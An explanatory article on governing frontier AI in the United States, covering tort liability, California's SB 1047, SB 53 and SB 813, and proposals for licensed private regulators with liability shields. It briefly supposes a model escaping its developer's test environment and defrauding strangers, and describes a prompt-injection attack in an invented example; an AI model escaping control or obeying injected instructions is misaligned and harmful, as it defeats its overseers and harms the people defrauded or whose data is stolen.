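# Private governance and transparency rules for frontier AI: licensed private overseers, liability protection, disclosure and whistleblower laws

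## What lies between a federal AI regulator and no regulation?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The United States has no federal agency that must approve these models before the public can use them, and lawmakers disagree about whether it should have one. Two approaches lie between such an agency and no new law. Under private governance, government licenses private bodies to check AI developers, and developers that submit to the checks gain some protection from lawsuits. Under transparency-only rules, developers must disclose their safety practices and serious incidents and may not punish whistleblowers, but no one sets safety standards for them or approves their models. California enacted a transparency law, SB 53, in 2025. Its private governance bill, SB 813, originally offered certified developers protection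 from lawsuits, but it became law in September 2026 without that protection.

Most products reach the market without a regulator of their own. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) gives some reasons for treating AI models differently. Developers want their models to match or exceed people at any mental task that can be done on a computer, and those tasks include fraud, intimidation and cyberattacks. Anyone who can run a model can run many copies, so one successful misuse can quickly become thousands. Ball also estimated that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, which makes it available to many more people. And the researchers who build the models cannot fully explain how they work or predict what they will do.

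### What courts do by default

Where no special statute exists, courts govern frontier AI through tort liability, the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. Courts act only after a model has contributed to some harm. The injured person sues, usually in a state court, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer must pay.

Courts usually look for negligence, which means causing harm by taking too little care. If a company's own tests show that its model guides users through bank fraud, and the company releases it without adding safeguards, it may be negligent toward the people those users defraud. The level of caution that a court expects is called the standard of care. In thick fog, for example, it requires drivers to slow down even if the speed limit allows them to go faster. For some defective products, American courts apply strict liability, which means the maker must pay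 for the harm however careful it was.

Nobody yet knows what standard of care a court would expect of a frontier AI developer. Ball thinks few people would object to holding a company liable if its model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding strangers. Liability is harder to settle when a customer misuses a model to hurt a third party. In those cases courts ask whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that this test is hard to apply to general intelligence, because a system that can help with almost any mental task has no obvious limit on its foreseeable misuses, while a railroad has a limited range of them.

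The slowness of the courts makes this worse. The great majority of tort cases are dismissed or settled, so they set no precedent, and the few that reach a jury can produce very different awards for similar injuries. Ball grants that courts have a real advantage, since judges respond to harms that have occurred, while legislators who write rules in advance have to guess. That advantage is greatest where harms are small and frequent enough for courts to learn from them. It is much weaker for a rare disaster, because the first case would come only after the disaster had happened.

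In September 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, urged California's governor to sign SB 53 and complained that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. His complaint appeared in *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The comparison holds for rules that apply before a sale, such as kitchen inspections, but both businesses can be sued in the same courts after someone gets hurt.

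Legislators who want to change this default have a few standard tools:

- A **safe harbor** shields a company from a kind of liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, a statute could bar fraud victims from suing a developer over a customer's scam if the developer had passed that year's safety audit.
- A **rebuttable presumption** is a weaker shield, under which the court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. In the same example the victims could still sue, but they would have to show that the developer was careless despite the audit.
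- **Preemption** is the displacement of state law by federal law. In mid-2025, as Government Technology reported in *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*, federal lawmakers were considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have preempted state AI laws.

The difference between the two shields may be larger in practice than on paper. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on how much evidence a court requires to outweigh the audit.

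### SB 1047, the veto and the working group

California's first serious attempt to improve on the default was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that set duties in advance and attached penalties to them. The legislature passed it in 2024. *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes the bill. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to prevent it. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required developers to hire an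 outside auditor, who would follow standards set by a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models.

If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer would also have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. The state attorney general could also have sued for damages or asked a court to order the developer to stop.

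Opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and several trade groups. They focused on the liability provisions, which they said would stifle small companies. According to Transformer's September 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, some also made the misleading claim that developers could go to jail for other people's misuse.

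Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His message, which the California State Senate printed in *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), gives different reasons. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although a smaller specialized model might be as dangerous or more so, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions whenever a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He nonetheless wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

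Liability is missing from this list, and Newsom even called for "severe consequences for bad actors". According to Transformer, he gave in to industry pressure, but the message alone is not enough to confirm or refute this. His complaint about size has had little influence on later law, since SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Three of them led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025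 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17.

Bommasani and colleagues take no side on any bill. They offer principles under the motto "trust but verify", most of which concern information. They say developers should publish more about how they acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards. Developers should also report harmful incidents to government, and employees who report problems should have legal protection. Outside experts should be able to test models under a safe harbor that would shield the testers, but not the developer, from legal trouble for testing. A summary on a law firm's blog, Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), also lists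 public disclosure and third-party risk assessment among the main recommendations.

Information comes first because the experts could not agree on the risk. Bommasani and colleagues found clear evidence of harms such as scams and privacy violations. For AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of human control, the evidence was growing but partial. Some experts placed those dangers decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm possible within months. A legislature may impose useless rules if it acts early or act too late if it waits. Rules that force information into the open let it act before the disagreement is settled.

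Bommasani and colleagues base their case for verification largely on the history of the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public campaigns that stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on each pack, and the companies lobbied against anything stronger. Much of what they knew came out only through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, because a company can disclose something and still mislead, though they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The analogy is also limited because scientists could count lung cancers by the 1950s, and nobody can yet count AI catastrophes in the same way. An independent check on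 AI safety claims therefore has to rely on test results and forecasts, which are easier to dispute.

Transformer observed that the group's proposals mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but without serious discussion of legal liability. That is nearly right, though Bommasani and colleagues do suggest that a developer whose safety information is public and independently verified would be less exposed to lawsuits. They do not propose a statute to provide that protection. After June 2025, the debate in California was mostly about what developers should disclose and who should check it, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, created no new liability for harm.

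### Five options, by how much the state decides

Current proposals range roughly from those in which the state decides nothing in advance to those in which it decides whether each model may be released.

| Option | What the state decides | Who decides what is safe enough | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Nothing until someone sues | The developer, then a judge or jury after harm | Ordinary tort law |
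| Disclosure only | What developers must publish and report | The developer, in public view | SB 53 |
| Licensed private overseers | Which private bodies may certify developers | The private body | Ball's framework |
| Mandatory audits | That every covered developer must face an outside auditor | Whoever writes the standard that the auditor applies | SB 1047 |
| Government approval | Whether each product may go on sale | A public agency | Pesticide registration |

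Disclosure changes more than the table suggests. SB 53 makes a large developer follow the safety document it publishes, so a company can break the law by breaking its own promise. The weakness is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise little. But tort law lacks a standard of care for the industry, and disclosure could supply one. As Transformer points out, judges and juries could use published policies to decide what counts as normal care, and a company that promises much less than its competitors might then look negligent.

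Under licensed private oversight, the state doesn't write the standard but can revoke the license of an overseer that does its job badly. Ball's version also lets developers stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits, which is the main reason to rank it below audits that are mandatory for all covered developers.

Mandatory audits are harder to place in this order because audits can test very different things. A draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have required yearly audits from 2030 onward. That date was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (July 2025). The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, but the developer would still have decided what was safe enough. Legislators dropped the requirement that September.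 SB 1047 would have given government a much larger say by having a state board set auditing standards. The order therefore reflects how compulsory each option is better than how strict it is, and a demanding private overseer could easily ask more of a company than a weak compulsory audit.

Government approval has a respectable record in other fields. Bommasani and colleagues cite pesticides, for which public agencies review toxicity studies, revisit old decisions as the science changes, and allow conditional registrations and emergency exemptions so that farmers can keep working. They also note that computing, unlike pesticide use, crosses borders. Ball objects on political grounds that a single agency with power over AI would give every profession that AI threatens, from lawyers to teachers, one place to lobby for delay. He adds that Congress might underfund the agency, as he says it has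 done with the bureau that enforces export controls on advanced chips. He concedes that lobbying is a risk in regulating almost any technology, and that the American and British governments had by most accounts staffed their AI safety institutes with capable people. Much of the disagreement over approval is about whether a public agency could keep its expertise and independence once so much money depended on its decisions.

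AGI-aware conservatives have a particular stake in disclosure and in licensed private overseers. They are people on the American right who favor light regulation and also expect to soon see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, or something close to it. Their preference for light regulation makes them wary of an agency with approval power, and their expectation of AGI makes it hard for them to be content with lawsuits after harm occurs.

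## How would licensed private regulators work?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier developer Anthropic, proposed licensing private overseers for AI in a 2020 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Their 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, developed the idea in more detail, and the law journal Jurimetrics published a revised version in 2026. Dean Ball names their work as one of the largest influences on his April 2025 framework. The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark would require companies to take part, while Ball would make participation voluntary.

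### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose that government decide what AI regulation must achieve and that private regulators compete to find ways of achieving it. They want to fix two problems with the usual ways of regulating AI. Legislatures and agencies answer to voters but cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough, which Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit. Industry has the technical knowledge, but if companies or industry bodies write the standards, people whom nobody elected decide how much risk the public should bear, which they call the democratic deficit.

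In one proposed example, the government sets a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and invites private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, to apply for licenses. Each applicant must show that its method can keep accidents below the maximum. Every carmaker must then hire one of the licensed regulators. The regulator might demand access to the cars' driving data, use machine learning to spot dangerous behavior and order the carmaker to deal with it. It can impose requirements and collect fines because the carmaker has signed a contract with it and the government has authorized it to do so. The government tracks accidents involving each regulator's clients. If there are too many, it can attach conditions to the regulator's license, suspend it or revoke it.

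A carmaker that finds its regulator slow or expensive may switch to another. In theory it cannot switch to a laxer one, because every licensed regulator must meet the same target for accident rates. Regulators would therefore compete on cost and efficiency but not on the level of safety. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw investment and engineers into tools for checking AI, which now attract far less money than AI itself.

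All of this depends on the government's ability to measure the outcome, which is easy for car crashes but not for AI-assisted biological attacks. For the harder case, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which deliberately attacks a model to find out what harmful help it can give. A panel of experts would award the licenses. At first the panel would apply only the general principle that a red-teaming company's work must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks will not make the model more useful to terrorists who want to produce biological toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the licensed companies often, and add more specific requirements or numerical measures as they learned more.

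So at first, the outcome that government sets would be the judgment of an expert panel. That seems workable, but it brings back part of the problem Hadfield and Clark set out to solve, because the panel must know enough about frontier models to tell a thorough red team from a superficial one. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to hire more technical experts.

Hadfield and Clark also warn that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that point. If four regulators shared six developers, some would have only one client, and they would risk losing it if they were strict. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. These would help against a dominant regulator but would not increase the number of developers.

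One attraction of private regulators is that they can work in several jurisdictions at once. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Regulators 1 to 3 audit the training data, 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the results, and 7 asks juries to review cases. Canada licenses all seven, Japan licenses 1 to 6, and the United Arab Emirates licenses 4 to 7. A company that hires regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan, and one that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. The three governments don't have to agree on a common rule. Ball applies the same reasoning to American states, which he expects to license the same private bodies.

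### Ball's commission and the bodies it would license

Ball keeps the licenses and the competition but makes participation voluntary, and developers who opt in receive the safe harbor. He describes this as a market test between his system and ordinary tort law. But it tests which one developers prefer, and the people their customers might harm have no say in that choice.

Ball worked on the idea partly as a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that explores private governance and was considering pursuing it in state policy. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, a frontier model developer, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

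In Ball's system, a legislature creates a commission that sits at the top. In a federal version, some seats would go automatically to officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress and the president would fill the others, ideally with people from outside government. In a state version, the attorney general and the heads of public research universities could hold the fixed seats.

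The commission reviews applications from private bodies, audits those bodies periodically before renewing their licenses, investigates them if something goes wrong, and revokes the license of any that behaves negligently, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations. It has no general power to write rules. It should judge applicants only on whether they are independent of the industry and competent to prevent physical injury and loss of property. Ball wants the statute to forbid other considerations, so that a commission could not, for example, withhold a license until a private body adopted the commission's views on political bias.

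This limit is meant to match the bodies' duties to the legal protection developers receive. Tort lawsuits are mostly about injury and lost property, so a private body that protects developers from those lawsuits should work on preventing those harms. If legislators also wanted the bodies to police algorithmic bias, Ball says, they would have to add protection from civil rights lawsuits.

Each private body would publish its own technical standards for safety and security, design its own tests and check the developers it oversees. Ball leaves the content of the standards open but lists some precautions that only a frontier developer can take, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests, and hardening models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

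*Putting private governance into action*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, outlines a plan for licensed private regulators. A developer that wants legal protection picks a regulator, shows that it meets the standards and receives a certificate. The regulator then audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate, and with it the legal protection, if the developer stops complying. The developer can leave at any time, but it then loses both as well.

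The certificate covers the company rather than a particular model. Ball argues that laws that target models by size become outdated, because today's frontier models will soon be ordinary and the laws will start to cover small firms. Developers also update their models almost weekly. The first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from training after the main run, would have fallen below many existing thresholds even though they were clearly at the frontier.

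Staffing the private bodies would be awkward because much of the necessary expertise is inside the frontier companies, and people who leave those companies may still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry, but he doesn't choose among these options.

In the regulatory markets Hadfield and Clark propose, government would decide how much safety is enough and leave the methods to private regulators. Under Ball's framework the private body decides both, and the commission judges only whether the body is competent and diligent. Hadfield and Clark's worry about unelected people making public decisions therefore applies to Ball's version too. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later set targets for the private bodies, such as a maximum number of incidents involving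 injury or property damage, once there is enough data on real harms. Until then, the public would control the standards mostly through the power to close down a body that has failed.

### What the shield covers

The safe harbor in Ball's paper protects a certified developer from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The table shows how it applies in some cases.

| Event | Does the safe harbor protect a certified developer? |
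|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to defraud strangers | Yes |
| A customer commits the same fraud after the developer recklessly ignored the danger | No |
| A model escapes from the developer's own test environment and defrauds strangers | No, because no customer misused it |
| The developer's badly managed data center explodes and damages a neighbor's house | No, because this is ordinary corporate liability |
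| Someone sues the developer under a consumer protection or civil rights statute | No, because the claim is not a tort claim |

In the first case the victims could still sue the customer who defrauded them, if they could find him and he had any money.

A developer loses its safe harbor if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. The safe harbor does protect it from liability for ordinary negligence. A company that releases a model after its own tests have shown that it helps with bank fraud might well count as reckless, and a certificate would not protect it. If the company instead ran its fraud tests sloppily and missed the problem, that may be ordinary negligence, for which an uncertified company could have to pay and a certified one would not. The main dispute about Ball's plan and the original version of California's SB 813 is whether the public gets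 enough in return for this protection.

Ball offers several ways to weaken the shield. One is to limit it by the size of the harm. With a threshold of $500 million in property damage, victims of a $40 million fraud could not sue the developer, but victims of a $2 billion cyberattack could. Above the threshold, the developer would have either no special protection or a rebuttable presumption in its favor. Legislators could set a similar threshold for deaths. They could also replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption for all claims, though Ball expects some developers would then decide joining was not worth the trouble.

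Ball acknowledges a practical problem with a damage threshold. Courts normally determine damages during a lawsuit, but here someone must estimate them beforehand to determine whether the lawsuit can proceed. He suggests that the statute name a neutral third party to make the estimate.

Ball's newsletter post describes a broader liability shield than the paper does. The post's version would cover all tort liability in the state that adopts it, and could protect even a developer whose own model escaped.

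Developers would join because they fear being held liable in court. The Dispatch points out that the system therefore works only while court rulings are hard to predict. If judges settled on a clear standard of care for frontier AI, a developer could meet it and do without a certifier. So a legislature that wanted more developers to join would have a reason to leave the law uncertain for those that don't.

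### Companies A and B, and lenient regulator C

Developers choose their own certifiers, and every certificate brings the same legal protection, so developers have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. Certifiers that want more developers then have a reason to demand less. Ball calls this a race to the bottom and would counter it by making developers share the consequences when a certifier fails.

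In his example, companies A and B both build frontier models, and both choose private regulator C, which is known as the most lenient on the market. C oversees B poorly, and one of B's models causes major harm. The commission then revokes C's license, so both companies lose their safe harbor, even though A's models hurt nobody.

The rule penalizes A for having picked a bad regulator. If it works as Ball intends, A will consider before signing up whether C is easy on B as well as on A, and will have a reason to go elsewhere or press C to be stricter with everyone. Developers usually know more about one another's technical shortcuts than a government commission does, so they are in a good position to notice a lax regulator.

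The newsletter post tells a longer version of the story, with companies called "Ganthropic" and "BlopenAI" and a regulator called ARO. Ganthropic releases a model that is vulnerable to a well-known kind of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts his own instructions into the model's input. A fix exists, but it takes a lot of computing power. The attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. Several state attorneys general investigate and find that ARO had quietly exempted Ganthropic from some requirements because the company was short of computing power. ARO loses its license, and all its clients lose their protection. BlopenAI, which did nothing wrong, can look for a new regulator, but Ganthropic may not find one willing to take it on.

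That ending is fair to BlopenAI, but it weakens the deterrent, because an innocent company that can get a new certificate within weeks has lost little. In an invented example, C's leniency saves company A $5 million a year, and there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that the commission revokes C's license. If revocation would cost A $20 million in new audits and temporary exposure to lawsuits, the expected cost is $400,000 a year, so A is better off financially staying with C. Revocation would have to cost A more than $250 million for the expected cost to exceed the savings.

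Retroactive liability could raise the cost that far. If A lost protection for everything its customers had done while C certified it, old claims would be revived. Ball mentioned a milder version to a reader, in which a company would become liable after the fact for a harm serious enough to make it lose its own certificate. That would punish B more heavily without changing A's position.

The commission might also hesitate to revoke a license. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader asked what would stop a cavalier regulator from certifying developers with as little oversight as possible. Ball pointed to the oversight bodies in each state that adopted the system and to the threat of revocation. He described revocation as very expensive for a state to carry out, so that only a severe harm would justify it, and he considers this an advantage because it makes regulators pay special attention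 to major harms. His paper calls revocation a "blunt instrument", and it becomes harder to use as C gains clients. If every frontier developer in the country used C, revoking its license would remove protection from all of them at once, and the commission might well look for an excuse not to. The threat is therefore least believable after a race to the bottom has happened. It is more useful early on, when C has few clients and the commission can revoke its license as a warning to others without disrupting the whole industry.

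### Why Ball prefers private bodies to an agency

Besides worrying that professions could lobby an agency and Congress could underfund it, Ball objects that regulation is usually a monopoly. Most Americans distrust monopolies in other goods, he says, yet almost everyone assumes that government must be the only supplier of regulation. If several bodies offered it, a developer could leave one that had become slow or needlessly complicated, and a new body with a better method could enter the market. Bodies could also specialize, for example in startups, robotics or open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so their developers cannot monitor how people use them.

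Another of Ball's reasons is that he expects the overseers of advanced AI to need advanced AI themselves, so that they can generate new tests automatically or have AI agents monitor a developer continuously. Government agencies tend to adopt new technology late, and he thinks it risky to assume they will do better this time. This is plausible, but it depends on tools that hardly existed when he wrote, and he says nobody yet knows what AI will make possible in governance.

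Frontier developers would benefit from sharing information about dangers and defenses, but companies that share it directly with competitors risk an antitrust investigation, so they need a go-between. Ball thinks they would tell a neutral private body more than they would tell an agency that could use the information against them. He notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already begun to act as one. But a body that developers trust to keep their secrets may not tell the public much, a drawback Ball does not dwell on.

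Finally, he thinks private bodies would be easier to fund, since philanthropists are already keen to pay for AI governance. A body funded by donations would depend less on the developers it certified, but more on its donors.

Ball acknowledges that private regulators, like government ones, would struggle to hire experts, define AI and answer technical questions that may have no good answers. He proposes the system for the transition to advanced AI, after which a stricter or looser one might suit better.

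Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, broadly agrees with Ball but doubts that the approach will hold up for transformative AI or where governments treat AI as a matter of national security. These doubts are reasonable. A safe harbor matters much less to a company whose biggest customer is a defense ministry than to one that sells to the public and fears lawsuits.

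### Questions from Brundage and other readers

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found the plan appealing enough to comment on a shared copy of Ball's post, and Ball replied to some of his comments. Brundage published the exchange as *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, noting that it reached no conclusion and that he still had a lot to say in response. He was no longer sure he endorsed everything he had said, because he found some of Ball's replies very thoughtful. He thought the plan deserved a serious hearing because it might have a chance in the political climate of the time.

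In the comments on Ball's Hyperdimensional post, one reader doubted that anybody knew how to test AI well enough to certify it. Ball agreed that this was still largely true, though much less so than a year earlier, and said that the system could not start for another year or so, by which time the tests would be better. Another commenter said that most existing standards only support process audits, which check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its model is safe. The weakness of the tests may be the most serious practical objection to the plan, because a developer gets the safe harbor as soon as it is certified, whether or not the tests are any good.

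The same skeptic wondered whether insurance would be more direct. Developers would buy cover against lawsuits, and insurers would charge careless developers more. Ball liked the principle and expects AI governance to end up with some sort of price on risk. But he said insurers were staying away because nobody could calculate the risks without a lot of data from real use, and he wanted his system to speed up that use. The skeptic replied that certifiers would have the same problem, because it is hard to see how anybody can certify that a company has dealt with a risk nobody understands well enough to price.

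Someone else asked what would happen if a certified startup built an agent to give elderly people financial advice and it scammed them out of millions. Ball said it would depend on the facts, especially whether the startup ran the service itself or sold the model to wealth management firms that ran it. He said any company following basic standards in good faith would probably catch such an egregious problem early, so a failure like this would suggest misconduct, which the liability protection doesn't cover. His answer addresses the worst developers, but not a case in which the developer was honest, the certifier was competent and neither foresaw the scam. The victims would then have to recover their money from somebody else.

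Ball conceded more to a reader who feared that government would pressure the private bodies, as it has pressured the organizations that accredit American universities. He replied that people will worry about the motives of whoever sets standards, and that competition between bodies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Two versions without a license

Other supporters of private oversight would do without both the license and the safe harbor. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary consensus standards, like those for the USB-C plug and the format of web pages. Engineers, companies and sometimes academics and civic groups draft these standards together in a standards organization, and companies adopt them if they find them useful. The standards can cover technical matters, such as a uniform procedure for testing reliability, or management, such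 as how a company should organize its handling of risk.

Mueller and Yoo recommend this approach as "second-best." A perfect regulator would be accountable to voters, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to run, but these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, and the people who know most about a technology often have a financial interest in it. Citing the economist Harold Demsetz, they warn against rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an imaginary one. They say that, compared with actual government regulation, voluntary standards draw on people closer to the technology, change faster, cross borders more easily and let companies try competing standards at the same time. They acknowledge that nobody has to follow such standards and that industry may capture the process, but they think careful design and government support can keep both problems manageable.

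Hadfield and Clark are much more skeptical of standards organizations. One of their examples is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness and assess its impact against them, but the company decides what fairness means and how to measure it. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. The public must pay to read the standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022.

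Hadfield and Clark's deeper objection is that elected governments, rather than engineers, should decide questions such as what counts as discrimination by an algorithm, because people disagree about the answer. In the 1830s, a private institute in Philadelphia wrote safety standards for steam boilers, which often exploded on riverboats. The institute could do this without a public vote because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode.

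For the worst risks of frontier AI, however, the boiler comparison supports Mueller and Yoo, since hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help to make a biological weapon. People still disagree about how much testing and delay it is worth to prevent this, but that is a narrower political question. A more serious gap in Mueller and Yoo's case is that they mostly compare voluntary standards with conventional government regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act. Even if standards are better than that, they may not be better than licensed regulators, who can take a certificate away. Ball's private bodies could also combine the two approaches by adopting consensus standards instead of each writing its own.

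Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, would leave more to the market. His August 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Case for Private AI Governance*, uses "private governance" to mean the rules that companies set for their own products. He first objects on constitutional grounds to state AI laws that in effect bind companies everywhere, because people in other states cannot vote out the legislators responsible or escape the laws by moving. Customers, he argues, can leave a company whose rules they dislike, as long as the market is healthy enough to offer alternatives.

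Frazier also thinks that companies are better places to test policies than states. Even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents. Companies measure the results of a change and can reverse it quickly, while states often fail to repeal laws that do not work. He concedes that some companies will withhold their findings, especially if a safeguard helps the public but hurts profits.

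Frazier's solution is the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company sell a new product before the state has settled on rules for it. The company faces lighter consequences for certain harms. In return, it shares more information with the government and may have to give customers a quick way to report problems. The state can also run experiments, such as asking companies in the sandbox to try different privacy notices. Utah has used a sandbox for financial technology, and Frazier would like more of them.

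This resembles Ball's bargain in that a company accepts scrutiny in return for legal relief, but the scrutiny comes from the state rather than a private certifier. It may suit consumer products well, because people who dislike a chatbot's privacy settings can switch to another one. It does less for the harms that worry people about frontier AI, because many of them fall on people who don't use the product. A victim of AI-assisted fraud, for example, may never have used the model and so couldn't have avoided the harm by switching.

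By July 2026, Google was proposing a more formal arrangement, a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, which its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, discussed on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Walker, 2026). It would be an industry-based body under a federal agency, like the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Because there would be only one, developers could not shop around for a lenient regulator or leave a bad one.

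## What did California's SB 813 propose, and what became law?

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced SB 813 on February 21, 2025, as a bill that would have required occupational therapists to keep client records for ten years instead of seven. A month later he replaced that text with a plan for private AI regulators, which he rewrote several times over the next year and a half. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page in the news organization's tracker of California bills, collects the successive texts, the votes and legislative staff's analyses.

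The March 2025 text of SB 813 would have let a company defeat almost any lawsuit over injury or property damage if its AI product held a certificate. The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 creates no certificate, and it makes an audit only one piece of evidence that a court may weigh.

| Text | Private bodies | Who designates them | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Multistakeholder regulatory organizations | Attorney general | A certificate defeats the claim unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional |
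| May 1, 2025 | The same | Attorney general | The court presumes that a certified product's developer took reasonable care, until contrary evidence appears |
| January 5, 2026 | Independent verification organizations | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | None |
| July 2, 2026 | The same, as a higher tier of auditor | Business and Consumer Services Agency, under a commission's criteria | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
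| August 26, 2026 (enacted) | The same, without the two tiers | Government Operations Agency | The same as in July |

### The original bargain

Under the March 2025 text, the attorney general would have designated one or more private multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. An applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers, make them disclose incidents and decide when an updated model needed a new certificate. The plan also had to address cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or escape their developers' control.

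The attorney general would have decided whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", which the bill did not define, but could not have modified the plan. The private body would therefore have chosen the safety standard, as in Dean Ball's framework. To earn a certificate, a developer would have had to exercise "heightened care" and follow best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. The bill covered every AI model or application deployed in California, so a maker of customer service chatbots could have sought a certificate as easily as a frontier developer.

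Certification would give a developer an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The defense would apply if the product was certified when the injury happened, and the only exception would be intentional misconduct. Ball's safe harbor would end if a developer was reckless or grossly negligent, but this defense would not.

The defense also covered more than developers. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the fleet company nor the developer liable. The bill's only penalty was that the private body might lose its designation.

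### How the liability protection disappeared

The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 29, 2025. Its staff had strongly criticized the bill, and McNerney agreed to weaken the liability protection before the committee approved it 10–0. The amended text of May 1 replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. Fleet companies and other users of a certified product lost their protection. Certificates would now cover particular models and applications, whereas Ball wanted to certify the company.

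The new presumption was very weak, because a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. It would mostly have defeated plaintiffs who had no evidence of carelessness, and they would probably have lost anyway. Most of the legal protection was therefore gone by May 2025, eight months before it was formally removed.

The bill next went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews costs. Its staff expected the attorney general to need more money to vet the private bodies. They also thought the presumption might encourage lawsuits, but that reasoning is hard to follow because the presumption favored defendants. The committee held the bill on May 23, and it did not advance again that year.

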